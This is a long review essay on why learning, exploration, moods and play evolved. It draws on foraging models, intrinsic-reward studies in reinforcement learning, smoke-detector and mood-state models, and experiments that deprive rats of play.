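The strange bush is full with probability *p*. A bird that checks first takes the 10 berries if they are there and otherwise goes to the familiar bush for 6, so it averages 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*). A bird that cannot check averages 6 or 10*p*, whichever is larger. The value of the information is the difference between the two birds' averages. It peaks at 2.4 berries when *p* is 0.6, where both bushes give the uninformed bird the same average. When *p* is 0.9, the uninformed bird would go to the strange bush anyway and would usually be right, so checking adds only 0.6.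 When *p* is 0 or 1, there is no uncertainty and the value is zero.

It is also zero if the familiar bush holds 11 berries. The bird may have no idea what is in the strange bush, but nothing it could find there would change its choice. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) states the general principle that information is valuable only if it leads an animal to change its behaviour in a way that improves its fitness.

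Suppose the bird can no longer check the strange bush without giving anything up, but has to spend a day there to find out, and that each bush regrows the same crop every night. If *p* is 0.5, the bird gets 5 berries on average on the day it tries the strange bush, 1 fewer than usual. On every later day it can go to the better of the two bushes, which gives it 8 berries on average, 2 more than usual. With only one day left to live, the bird loses 1 berry on average by exploring. With two days it gains 1, and with ten days it gains 17. A longer horizon makes information more valuable because the bird gives up berries once to get it and can use it many times. For the same reason, an animal should do most of its exploring early in life.

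This assumes that the bush stays the same. If its crop can change overnight, a bush that is full today might have only a 0.55 probability of being full tomorrow. The bird could then expect 5.5 berries there tomorrow, and would still do better at the familiar bush. Finding the strange bush full gives the bird some information about tomorrow, but not enough to change where it feeds. In this example, the strange bush could be worth trying only if its probability of staying full were above 0.6.

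### When learning pays

In 1991 David Stephens pointed out that change between generations and change within a lifetime have opposite effects on the value of learning. Behavioural ecologists had previously said only that animals learn because the world changes. If the best bush to feed from stays the same for thousands of generations, birds can inherit a preference for it without having to learn. If the best bush differs from one generation to the next, an inherited preference will often be wrong, and a bird benefits from learning which bush is best, provided the answer stays true long enough to be useful. When the best bush changes at random from day to day, experience is as poor a guide as inheritance, and a bird should keep to whichever fixed habit works best on average. Selection should therefore favour learning when conditions differ between generations but stay predictable within a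 lifetime. Later laboratory experiments tested this prediction directly.

Eliassen and colleagues give the example of an arctic fox. In early spring it may come across a starved reindeer, but this happens so rarely and unpredictably that the fox would gain little by learning where reindeer die. A few months later it feeds on eggs and chicks at a bird cliff. It finds food there often, and some parts of the cliff are consistently easier to hunt than others, so learning is more likely to be worthwhile.

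To measure how much, they simulated foragers that searched one patch of food after another and had to decide when to leave each one. Some followed an inherited rule for how long to go without enough food before moving on. Others adjusted this rule according to how good recent patches had been. When the overall food supply stayed constant, learning had no value, even though a constant supply is the easiest to learn about. The inherited rule was already as good as it could be, and learners lost time travelling to sample more patches.

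Learners did better than the foragers with the fixed rule when food became more plentiful over the season, but worse when food declined, although the environment was changing just as much. Learners did most of their sampling at the start, which in a declining season was when food was richest and lost time did the most harm. How much a changing environment favours learning therefore depends partly on when the animal loses time to sampling.

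Eliassen and colleagues chose the rules they compared. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) instead let learning evolve or disappear in a population of 1,000 simulated animals. Each animal had a neural network of 10 connected units that estimated how nutritious a food item was from a cue such as its colour. The animal inherited the initial strengths of all its connections from its parent, with occasional mutations, but could adjust four of them through experience.

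The network learned by comparing the food quality it predicted with the actual quality. If it predicted 0.3 and the actual quality was 0.8, the error was 0.5. Each adjustable connection then changed by this error multiplied by the activity of the unit it came from and by an inherited learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a fully active unit, the connection would change by 0.25.

Each animal lived for 500 steps. It spent the first part of its life sampling random food items and correcting its network, which gained it no energy. For the rest of its life, it chose among five items at each step and ate the one its network rated highest. Animals that collected more energy had more offspring, so a step of learning was worthwhile only if it improved later choices enough to make up for the lost feeding time.

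In Kozielska and Weissing's model, the cue that signalled the best food stayed the same throughout an animal's life but shifted between generations. Cues lay on a circle with a circumference of 2. Kozielska and Weissing tried shifts of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, either every generation, every 10 generations or every 100. An animal that chose at random got about 41 percent of the energy in the best item on offer.

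With a shift of 0.4 in every generation, animals that could not learn did no better than this, because mutation and selection were too slow to keep up. At the other extreme, with a shift of 0.1 every 100 generations, inherited networks chose food almost as well as networks that learned, and animals that did not learn had more offspring because they spent their whole lives eating.

When the length of the learning period could evolve, it settled at a median of about 17 steps, or 3.4 percent of a 500-step life, in environments that changed every generation. It fell towards zero when the environment shifted slightly every 100 generations. In intermediate conditions, the outcome varied between runs of the same simulation, and in a few runs learning disappeared and later evolved again.

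Kozielska and Weissing found that the length and rate of learning were nearly the same wherever effective learning evolved, although they had expected the amount of learning to depend on how often and how much the environment changed. Populations that learned had largely stopped adapting genetically to changes in the environment, so each animal had to learn the current cues from scratch, even after a small change.

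Traits can disappear through selection against them or through relaxed selection, and both happened in the populations that lost learning. Selection removed the learning period because it took time away from eating. The learning rate then no longer affected how well an animal did, so it drifted to very different values in different runs. In populations that kept learning, the rate stayed close to 0.5.

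Learning evolved less often in short-lived animals, especially where genetic change could partly keep up with the environment. Each step of learning takes up 2 percent of a 50-step life, compared with 0.2 percent of a 500-step life. When short-lived animals did evolve learning, they learned for fewer steps, although these made up a larger share of their lives, and they chose food less well afterwards.

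The amount of useful food also affected whether learning evolved. Learning evolved less readily when nearly all the good food was concentrated around a few cues, because most of the items an animal sampled were worthless and gave it little information about where the good food was. This happened even though wrong choices did more harm, which might be expected to make learning more valuable. When the good food was spread over a wide range of cues, mistakes did less harm. With a lifespan of 50 steps and a shift of 0.25 every 10 generations, learning never evolved in this setting, but it evolved in about half of the runs with the standard spread.

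These results depend on how the simulation works. Kozielska and Weissing had to start every population with 20 steps of learning and keep that number fixed for 10,000 generations, because a random network gains nothing from learning at first. Their main result is therefore more about when learning persists than how it begins. The only drawback of learning in their model was lost time. In real animals, the ability to learn also takes resources to maintain even when it isn't used, so selection against unused learning may be stronger in nature. The effect of lifespan is less settled. Kozielska and Weissing describe another model in which short-lived animals should invest more in learning, because what they learned let them handle food faster.

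### Why an animal might enjoy exploring

An inherited number set how long the simulated animals explored, but real animals often seem to explore because they want to. Hungry rats sometimes investigate an unfamiliar space before they eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews such findings because they were a problem for the psychologist Clark Hull's view that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things an animal has learned to associate with satisfying them.

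Exploration stays attractive even after it stops leading to food, whereas learned rewards lose their attraction once the food stops. Children also begin to explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that it is useful. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution probably made exploration rewarding in itself.

They used reinforcement learning to test whether this would make sense. In reinforcement learning, a program, or agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Usually an engineer rewards the agent for what the engineer wants it to achieve. Singh and colleagues separated the reward from the goal, following an idea from an earlier paper, *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, by Singh, Lewis and Barto. The goal was fitness, a measure of how successful the agent's life had been. Fitness stood for reproductive success, and the agent did not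 itself pursue it. They then searched through many possible reward functions, or rules for what the agent finds rewarding. For each one, they had agents live out their lives in environments drawn from some range, learning to pursue that reward, and recorded the agents' average fitness. The best reward function was the one that produced the highest average.

*Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes an experiment in which agents moved around a grid and had to find food hidden in boxes. The highest-scoring reward functions rewarded agents for opening boxes as well as for eating. Opening a box did not itself increase fitness, but agents rewarded for it learned to find food more effectively.

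Singh and colleagues infer that wanting food and wanting to explore differ only in degree. Evolution built in both because they led to reproduction, but wanting food did so more directly. This also means that the best reward function depends on the environments the agents live in. For example, an urge to open boxes is useful where boxes tend to contain food, but not where they are always empty.

Their search was very slow because it tried nearly every candidate, according to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The survey describes later work that evolved such rewards as short mathematical formulas, for simulated bodies learning to move and for Atari video games. An earlier project, by Schembri and colleagues in 2007, is closer to play. Its simulated robots had a childhood in which they learned skills by pursuing their own evolved rewards, and evolution then selected the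 robots that used those skills best on adult tasks.

Researchers have also looked for exploration rewards that would work everywhere. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports some progress, but notes that all the candidates fail in characteristic ways, and that combining them might avoid some of these failures. This search leaves open where an agent's goals come from. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that theories which derive rewards from bodily needs still rely on evolution to explain those needs, so a full account of an agent's goals would have to include the evolution that produced them.

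Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found that when an agent's success depends on food, rewarding it for other things can help by compensating for its own limitations. Their agent looked for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. If the worm was further away than that, no move looked better than any other, and the agent wandered at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a reward for actions the agent had not taken recently in the same place, which made it search the corridors systematically.

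The additional reward helped most when the agent could plan a moderate distance ahead. In some cases it helped at least as much as planning two moves further. An agent that could not plan at all gained nothing because it ignored all rewards, and one that could plan eight moves ahead gained nothing because it could always work out a route to the worm. Sorg and colleagues expect that, more generally, a sufficiently capable planner would explore whenever it was worthwhile, even without the additional reward.

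They then gave the agent unlimited planning, but it could no longer see a worm until it reached it, and it could not remember which corridors it had checked. When rewarded only for eating, it found about one worm every 116,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random found one every 167. With the best combination of rewards, it found one every 13 steps. That combination put nearly seven times as much weight on doing something it had not done recently as on eating. An agent that remembered where it had looked, and used this when planning, found one every 9 steps.

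## Models of why moods and emotions evolved

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argue that emotions coordinate many responses at once, which helps when an animal has no time to work out the best response. Someone who suspects a stranger is following them at night needs to listen harder, ignore hunger, get more blood to the muscles and look for a way out, and each change would do less good without the others. On this view, fear sets off all these changes together, and natural selection shaped fear because similar dangers recurred over many generations.

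*The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders* (Nettle and Bateson, 2012) also describes emotions as sets of changes in thinking, motivation and physiology. The neural and hormonal mechanisms of fear are very similar in all vertebrates, which suggests that they are ancient and that selection has maintained them. In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse matches particular emotions to particular problems, such as disgust to infection, jealousy to a partner's infidelity and embarrassment to a loss of status.

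Many of these states are unpleasant, but lacking them can be worse. Nesse writes that people born unable to feel pain die in early adulthood. Nettle and Bateson cite evidence that people who are unusually slow to become anxious have a higher long-term risk of death, though these people may differ in other ways too.

### The smoke-detector argument

Nesse explains needless fear, such as fear at a rustle that is usually only the wind, by comparing it to a smoke alarm. Johnson (2013) points out that engineers deliberately make alarms sensitive enough to go off over burnt toast, because missing a real fire would be much worse.

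Suppose that fleeing uses 1 unit of energy and gives complete protection, while ignoring a real predator does damage equivalent to 1,000 units. If the chance of a predator is *p*, staying put does 1,000*p* units of damage on average, so the animal should flee whenever *p* is above 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 flights are unnecessary, yet the animal could not do better by fleeing less often. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives a milder case, in which fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does damage equivalent to 10,000, so the threshold is 1 percent.

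The number of false alarms depends on how common danger is and how well the animal recognises it. The table below assumes that fleeing is a loss of 1, that one cue in ten comes from a real danger, and that dangerous cues are on average two standard deviations stronger than harmless ones. Nesse worked out the first case, and the same formula gives the other two.

| Damage if the animal ignores a real danger | Flee if the chance of danger is above | Share of real dangers it flees from | Share of harmless cues it flees from |
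|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.96% | 91% |
| 10 | 10% | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 46% | 2% |

When the damage is only twice what the animal loses by fleeing, it does best to ignore more than half of the real dangers. If the damage is smaller than that loss, it should never flee, even when it is sure the danger is real.

A large loss counts as a small one if the animal can reverse it. In a contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Nesse stated the rule more generally, saying that a defence is worthwhile if its drawbacks are smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent. For example, if a bird can replace a stolen meal in ten minutes, guarding the meal saves it only ten minutes of foraging.

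Better information also reduces false alarms. If the cues in the first row were four standard deviations apart instead of two, the animal would flee from about 21 percent of harmless cues and still miss fewer than one danger in a thousand.

The argument explains why false alarms are common, but it does not show whether a given animal or person has the right number of them. Nesse found no measurements of how well animals' cues distinguish danger from noise, and the harm an animal would suffer if it did not flee is hard to estimate.

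An animal can also adjust its threshold through experience. Nesse expects the threshold to rise when a cue repeatedly turns out to be harmless and to fall after each narrow escape. This adjustment can go wrong in people who have panic attacks. They often react to an attack as if they had met a real danger, which makes another attack more likely, and some come to avoid leaving home.

Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, found that an animal that must decide many times whether to flee should often flee less readily, not more, where predators are more common. Their simulated animal used 1 unit of energy at each step and gained 2 by foraging. It died if it ran out of energy or foraged while a predator was present, and it could breed once it had saved 10 units. When the probability of a predator at each step rose from 5 to 20 percent, the animal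 did best to wait for a stronger sign of danger before it fled.

This is because fleeing only postpones the risk. The animal gets hungrier while it hides, and when it comes out the predators are as common as before. If the danger is likely to pass soon, hiding makes sense and the usual prediction holds. The prediction can also hold up to a point if the animal might die of something it cannot avoid, such as disease. Cichlid fish that had lived with high risk responded less strongly to alarm cues, roughly as the model predicts. So even an environment that is always dangerous need not favour constant anxiety.

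### Expectation and preparedness

Emotions often carry over into later situations as moods, so the animal doesn't return to the same thresholds after every event. Nettle and Bateson argue that this happens because recent experience contains information about what will happen next, and a mood stores that information in a form the animal can use quickly.

*On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* (Trimmer, Paul and colleagues, 2013) works out how little information an animal would need to store. In the model, an animal meets another that may be prey or a predator. It dies if it approaches a predator and loses a meal if it withdraws from prey. Delay is harmful in both cases, because prey escapes and predators get closer. An animal that takes time *T* to withdraw from a predator of speed *θ* survives with probability e^(−*θT*). At a speed of 0.1, its chance of survival is about 90 percent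 if it takes 1 unit of time and 61 percent if it takes 5.

The animal accumulates evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for approaching and one for withdrawing. As a simplified example, suppose each glimpse points to the right answer two times out of three. The animal adds 1 to its count for a glimpse that suggests prey and subtracts 1 for a glimpse that suggests a predator. If it approaches at +4 and withdraws at −4, it chooses wrongly about 6 percent of the time and needs about 11 glimpses on average. With boundaries at +2 and −2, it needs fewer than 4 glimpses on average but chooses wrongly 20 percent of the time.

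Preparedness brings both boundaries closer, so the animal decides faster but makes more mistakes. Expectation makes one decision easier to reach than the other. An animal that expects danger might approach only at +6 but withdraw at −2. It would then run away from a quarter of prey but approach only about 1 percent of predators.

The best boundaries depend on how likely a predator is, how fast predators and prey are, how much food the prey provides, and how much future reproduction the animal can expect. But the animal needs only the two boundaries to make the best decision, so expectation and preparedness can stand in for all of these factors. When a predator is very likely, the withdrawal boundary reaches zero, and the animal should flee without waiting for evidence.

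One surprising prediction is that a starving animal should be in a more positive state than a well-fed one, meaning readier to approach, because it has less to lose. Trimmer and colleagues point out that an animal may have become hungry while learning that its surroundings are dangerous, which would make its mood more negative.

Two numbers are enough partly because the model covers only a choice between two options, with one boundary for each. A model that also covered social life might need a third number to distinguish fear from anger. The model also leaves out the energy an alert animal uses and the other things it fails to notice while alert. It shows that a simple mood could guide such decisions just as well as a much more detailed record of the environment could, but it does not show that brains work this way.

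### Mood as momentum

Trimmer and colleagues take the animal's expectations as given. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) propose that mood also helps an animal form those expectations. In their account, mood tracks whether recent rewards have been better or worse than expected, and makes new rewards seem larger or smaller accordingly.

Suppose a monkey expects 10 fruits on each of three trees, and moves its expectation for each tree a fifth of the way towards what it finds there. After heavy rain, every tree has 20. At the first tree, the monkey raises its expectation from 10 to 12. The surprise improves its mood, so the 20 fruits on the second tree might seem like 25, and it raises its expectation for that tree to 13. By the third tree, 20 fruits might seem like 30, and it raises its expectation to 14. Without a mood, it would have raised its expectation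 to only 12 for each tree. The exaggeration helps because all the trees have improved for the same reason.

Mood can also help when rewards keep changing in the same direction. Suppose spring is coming and a tree has 2 more fruits every week. A monkey that moves its expectation halfway towards each new crop will always be about 4 fruits behind. If a good mood makes every crop look 4 fruits larger than it is, the monkey will predict the next one correctly. When the crop stops growing, it will expect too much until disappointment brings its mood back down.

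People's moods seem to follow surprises. In an experiment that Eldar and colleagues describe, people's happiness depended less on their total winnings than on whether they were doing better than expected, and a smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. In another experiment, people played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second, about equally good set. Among participants with unstable moods, those who won on the wheel later preferred the second set, and those who lost preferred the first.

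The experiment shows that mood can distort what people learn about rewards, but the distortion was a mistake, because the wheel had nothing to do with the machines. Eldar and colleagues argue that moods must have been a considerable advantage overall, because they are so common and affect us so much. This is the argument from cost again, with the same weaknesses. They also describe a feedback loop in which a bad mood makes outcomes look worse, which causes more disappointment and lowers the mood further, possibly contributing to depression.

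### Mood as a running balance of costs and benefits

Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues proposed a different model, called MAGNETO, in 2023. In this model, an animal's mood is the average value of all the actions open to it, which it learns from the rewards and costs of those actions. If gathering fruit is worth 4, hunting 2 and digging for roots 0, the animal's mood is 2. If the value of gathering fruit rises to 10, its mood rises to 4, and it becomes more willing to put effort into hunting as well. The extra effort is useful if prey becomes plentiful in the same season as fruit, but otherwise it wastes energy. According to a project description from ENS-PSL, a university in Paris, simulated animals with such a mood did better than those without one when rewards and costs from different sources rose and fell together, but not when they varied independently.

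In Eldar and colleagues' model, mood changes how an animal learns from a reward it has received, whereas in MAGNETO, mood directly changes what the animal chooses, even before any new reward arrives.

Heerema, Carrillo and colleagues (2023), in *Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions*, tested this direct effect on 102 people. They changed participants' moods with a general-knowledge quiz. During good periods, the questions were easier and half of the wrong answers still got a smiling face and a cheerful sound. During bad periods, the questions were harder and every wrong answer got a frown and a buzz. After each question, participants chose between a small sum of money with no conditions and €30 with one of four drawbacks: a risk of losing €10, a wait of up to a year, up to twelve flights of stairs to climb, or pages of meaningless text to copy out.

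Participants chose the €30 about 5 percentage points more often during good periods than during bad ones. A computer kept adjusting the offers to make the two options about equally attractive to each participant, because mood is most likely to affect a choice when neither option is clearly better. The adjustments partly offset any shift, since the computer improved whichever option a participant had been turning down. The shift was larger in people whose reported moods had changed more, but differences in how much positive feedback they got did not predict its size. Heerema and colleagues found that mood worked like a fixed bonus for the costly option, whatever the reward and the cost.

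The choices in this experiment were hypothetical. In a pilot with 21 people, some of the choices had real consequences and the effect was about the same size, but an earlier pilot with 25 people found no significant effect. The experiment also tested only half of MAGNETO. The quiz was unrelated to the outcomes of the choices, so the experiment could not show whether mood tracks the value of people's actions. Other work supports the broader idea that mood follows recent success. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) found that computational models captured people's changing moods well, and that how strongly feedback affected a person's mood was reasonably stable over time.

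It is harder to show that the bias is useful. The ENS-PSL project plans to have people choose among three actions. Rewards for the first two will rise and fall together, while rewards for the third will move in the opposite direction. If mood spreads from one action to the others, people should choose both the second and the third more often when the first is doing well. This would help them with the second action but hurt them with the third.

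### When a mood is worth having

A mood is useful only if recent experience helps to predict the near future. Suppose that ignoring a predator does ten times as much harm as fleeing, so an animal should flee when the chance of a predator is above 10 percent. A rustle has an 18 percent chance of being a predator on bad days and a 2 percent chance on good days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. If tomorrow has a 90 percent chance of being like today, the chance that a rustle tomorrow is a predator is 16.4 percent after a bad day and 3.6 percent after a good one, so the animal should stay anxious after a bad day and relax after a good one. If each day is independent of the one before, the chance is 10 percent either way, and a mood based on the previous day doesn't help the animal decide whether to flee.

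Conditions must also vary enough to change what the animal should do. If the chance were 12 percent on bad days and 11 percent on good ones, the animal should always flee. Nettle and Bateson therefore expect moods to be most useful when conditions last for a while but not for a lifetime. If conditions never change, an animal can keep the same thresholds all its life. Stephens similarly argues that learning is useful only when the world is neither fixed nor random.

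The models have different implications for a constant environment. If the smoke-detector argument is right, fear would persist with a fixed threshold as long as the environment contained serious dangers that were hard to recognise. In the 2013 model by Trimmer and colleagues, expectation and preparedness could each stay at one inherited value if the animal's own condition was also constant. But an animal's condition usually varies. A lame animal, for example, is more vulnerable to predators and will probably still be lame tomorrow, so mood could remain useful even in surroundings that never changed.

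In Eldar and colleagues' model, rewards that were always the same would cause no surprises, so mood would stay at its normal level. If rewards varied at random around a constant average, runs of good or bad luck would still cause moods, which would make the animal's predictions worse. Selection should then weaken the effect of mood on learning. In MAGNETO, a constant environment would leave the animal with a fixed willingness to take on costs, and chance successes would only distort that willingness.

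Whether the capacity for mood would then disappear depends partly on what it costs to maintain, which none of these models includes.

### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can make threats and promises credible by committing people to carry them out even when doing so is not in their interest. This function does not depend on a changing environment.

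In one of Frank's examples, a thief considers stealing a briefcase worth $200 from someone who would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. A purely calculating owner would not go to court, and a thief who knew this would take the briefcase. A thief who expects the owner to be furious and go to court anyway will leave it alone. The angry owner loses money only if the thief isn't deterred. Guilt can make promises credible in a similar way, because a person who would feel terrible about cheating, even with no chance of getting caught, is a safer business partner.

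This works only if other people can recognise the emotion and it is hard to fake. Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this by letting strangers talk for half an hour before a one-off game in which each could cooperate or cheat. The players' predictions of who would cheat were better than chance, though far from perfect.

Frank's theory predicts a mix of honest people and cheats. Suppose that two honest partners earn 4 each and two cheats earn 2 each, while a cheat paired with an honest partner earns 6 and leaves the partner with nothing. Honest people can check a partner's character at a cost of 1, which lets them find each other and earn 3. If more than three-quarters of the population is honest, honest people earn more by trusting whoever they meet, but cheats then earn more than honest people do. If fewer are honest, honest people earn more by checking,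 and cheats can pair only with each other and earn 2. The population therefore settles at three-quarters honest.

Such emotions would still be useful in a constant environment, because people would still be tempted to cheat. Reliable enforcement or lasting reputations might make these emotions useless, since either gives even a calculating person a reason to keep a promise.

### Whether the animal has to feel it

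The models of mood give reasons for an animal to have some internal variable that biases its decisions, but their equations would be the same if the animal had no conscious experience. A smoke alarm also responds to uncertain signs of danger at a well-chosen threshold, and it presumably feels nothing. Trimmer and colleagues say that they have not addressed why emotions feel like anything, or whether the feelings help with decisions. In Frank's account, too, the thief holds back because the owner will reliably go to court, whether or not the owner feels anything.

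Electrical stimulation of regions deep in the mammalian brain produces whole patterns of emotional behaviour, and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified seven basic emotional systems, including ones for fear, seeking and play. Paul and Mendl explain that Panksepp placed subjective experience at the core of these systems in both humans and other mammals, a view that some researchers still consider controversial. The stimulation experiments are good evidence that the systems coordinate behaviour, but concluding that a rat feels something when these systems are active also requires assuming that they work in rats as they do in us.

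Another reply is that feelings have a function of their own. Many animals have an older system that assigns value to rewards and punishers and a newer one that plans how to reach goals. Paul and Mendl describe a proposal that conscious emotions connect the two, so that the planning system can use the values the older one assigns. This would explain why an animal that plans might need feelings when a simpler one does not. But an unconscious signal could apparently carry the same information, and the proposal does not explain why it would not.

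Some philosophers deny that feeling an emotion needs a separate function to explain why it evolved. If fear is whatever state performs fear's functions, then selection for those functions is also selection for fear. Their opponents reply that we can imagine a system performing all the same functions without feeling anything. Studies of people with brain damage can show how decisions get worse when affect is impaired, but they cannot easily settle this dispute, because the damage may remove both a feeling and the processing behind it.

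## Experiments that take away play or feeling, or put a price on information

A model can show when play, curiosity or a mood would benefit an animal, but not what a real animal loses without it. To find that out, researchers raise rats without playmates and study people whose brain damage has blunted their emotions. Curiosity is harder to take away, so researchers usually measure how much food an animal will give up for information it cannot use.

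### Rats that grow up without play

Young rats play by competing to nuzzle the nape of each other's necks with their snouts. The rat being attacked runs away, turns to face its attacker, or rolls onto its back and counterattacks. In a serious fight, rats bite the rump and flanks instead, so an observer can tell when play has turned into aggression. Rats play most between 30 and 40 days of age. At that age, a rat that has pinned its partner often stands unsteadily on top of it instead of bracing its hind feet on the floor. Stark (2021), in *The Role of Play-Derived Experiences on the Development of the Medial Prefrontal*, cites a finding that this makes the pinned rat two to three times as likely to succeed in a counterattack.

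From the 1970s on, many researchers deprived rats of play by keeping them alone between weaning and sexual maturity. These rats grew up with social and cognitive problems, which were worst if they had been alone between 25 and 45 days of age. But these experiments can't show that the lack of play caused the problems, because a rat that lives alone also can't groom or huddle with other rats, and isolation is stressful.

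One way to reduce the problem is to give isolated rats a short daily period with a playmate. In an experiment by St John Wallis and colleagues, rats learned how to earn a reward and then had to adjust when the experimenters reversed the rule. Rats that had missed out on play used a simpler strategy and tended to repeat their old responses instead of using feedback. An hour of play a day partly restored their flexibility, but not the inhibitory signals in their medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps an animal stop an unsuitable response. An hour may have been too little, or the lack of company may have weakened these signals. The daily hour supplied company as well as play, so even the partial recovery does not fully separate their effects.

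Marquardt, VanRyzin and colleagues (2023), in *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior*, divided a cage between two siblings with a transparent barrier that had 98 holes. The rats could see, hear, smell and to some extent touch each other, but they could not wrestle. The study used 196 rats and compared the separated siblings with isolated rats and with pairs in ordinary cages. Some rats spent two weeks behind the barrier and others more than three weeks, and all went back to ordinary housing before the adult tests.

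The harm showed mainly in males. After the longer period, about 40 percent of the males from both deprived groups failed to ejaculate in two tests with a receptive female, compared with about 10 percent expected among ordinary male rats. Females showed no sexual deficit. Isolated males were also more aggressive towards an intruder, but the increase in males from behind the barrier was not quite statistically significant. Neither sex was more anxious or worse at remembering objects and recognising other rats.

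Some results do not fit the idea that less play does more harm. Males kept behind the barrier for two weeks were unusually keen on company as adults, but those kept there longer were not. The barrier also prevented huddling and most grooming. Stark adds that stress hormones remain high in rats behind such partitions, though Marquardt and colleagues found no sign of extra anxiety in their rats.

An adult companion solves much of this problem, because it huddles with a young rat and grooms it but seldom plays. In ten-minute sessions, adults attacked their young partner's nape about six times, whereas another young rat would have attacked more than 40 times. The young rats tried to make up for this by attacking about 80 times instead of the usual 51. But the adults held their partners down firmly after pinning them and used their greater size to get away when they were losing, so the two had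 little chance to swap roles.

Heather Bell and colleagues used this method in 2010, housing young female rats with one or three adults, or with one or three rats of their own age. They later examined nerve cells from two regions of the prefrontal cortex. A maturing brain normally prunes some of the branches through which its cells receive signals. Rats that had lived with playmates had more heavily pruned cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, and three playmates had no more effect than one. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, were more complex in rats that had lived with three companions rather than one, whether or not those companions played. Himmler, Mychasiuk and colleagues describe the same difference between the two regions in *Juvenile social experience and differential age-related changes in the dendritic morphologies*.

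This is strong evidence that play has an effect of its own, because the experiment varied play and the number of companions separately. It also suggests that turn-taking is the part of play that matters. The young rats that lived with adults attacked more often than others but lacked turn-taking, which *Groups of familiar male rats form unstable partner preferences when play fighting* identifies as the experience that seems to affect both social skill and the medial prefrontal cortex.

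A more heavily pruned cell is not necessarily a better one, so it matters whether behaviour also changes, as it did in Syrian hamsters. Burleson and colleagues (2016) left young males with their mothers until they were 42 days old, past the age at which hamsters play most, and then returned them to their littermates. As adults, they had longer and more branched cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, and they overreacted to being beaten by another hamster. St John Wallis and colleagues describe related work in which hamsters that had missed play became unusually submissive after a defeat, and an hour of play a day prevented this. Captive marmosets that received more invitations to play after a separation had lower stress hormones the next day. This is only a correlation, and relatives may have preferred to play with the animals that were already coping better.

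Researchers can't easily house young male rats with adults, because adult males defeat and stress them, and the young males start to court adult females at puberty. Stark instead paired playful Long Evans rats with rats of the same age and sex from the Fischer 344 strain, which play less. The difference appears to be genetic, because Fischer pups raised by more attentive mothers from other strains played no more than usual. A Fischer partner provides company and even some play, but attacks less and often ignores attacks. Both male and female Long Evans rats raised with these partners had poorer social skills as adults and altered cells in the medial prefrontal cortex.

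Stark found similar harm in both sexes, whereas Marquardt and colleagues found it mainly in males. The studies used different strains and tests, and Stark's test may have been better at detecting problems in females. In that test, two unfamiliar adults met in a neutral arena. Rats in this situation normally settle their relationship through rough play, and they have to match each other's movements to keep the play from becoming a fight.

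Some experiments have found little or no harm from limiting rats' play. In *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, researchers isolated rats during the three weeks when they play most and found only modest effects on behaviour. *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal* found that rats with less play experience responded as positively to being tickled by a human as other rats did. Play also doesn't guarantee social skill. According to *Early-age social play influences rat cognition* (2026), rats with similar opportunities to play can turn out very differently as adults, and nobody yet knows why.

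### Play without a cortex

Rats whose cortex is removed soon after birth still play about as much as other rats, although one might expect them to have no reason or no ability to play if play trains the cortex. Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw, in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, found that these rats attack each other's napes as often as normal rats do and, like normal rats, play less after puberty.

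Animals without a cortex play differently from normal ones. They run away from an attack more often and roll onto their backs less often, so they wrestle less. Normal adult males defend themselves differently depending on whether their partner is dominant or subordinate, but males without a cortex defend themselves the same way against all partners.

Removing smaller areas of the cortex showed which parts are responsible for these adjustments. Rats without an orbitofrontal cortex could coordinate their movements with a partner but did not adjust to its rank. Those without a medial prefrontal cortex did adjust to rank, but relied on simple dodges and were worse at matching a partner's movements. They had the same trouble when another rat tried to steal their food. *The modulation of play fighting in rats* reports that rats with damage to the motor cortex could still adapt to different partners,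 but their defence did not change with age as it usually does.

Temporarily silencing the medial prefrontal cortex, by contrast, reduces both attacks and pins. When a rat loses this tissue soon after birth, the rest of its brain has weeks to adapt, but a drug that silences the tissue leaves no time for that. The lack of an effect after early surgery therefore doesn't rule out that the cortex influences how much a normal rat plays.

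The surgery shows that the urge to play can survive without many of the abilities that play seems to improve. Pellis, Pellis and Bell (2010), in *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain*, place this urge in older brain regions below the cortex and argue that the cortex shapes play so that young rats get the right experiences at the right age.

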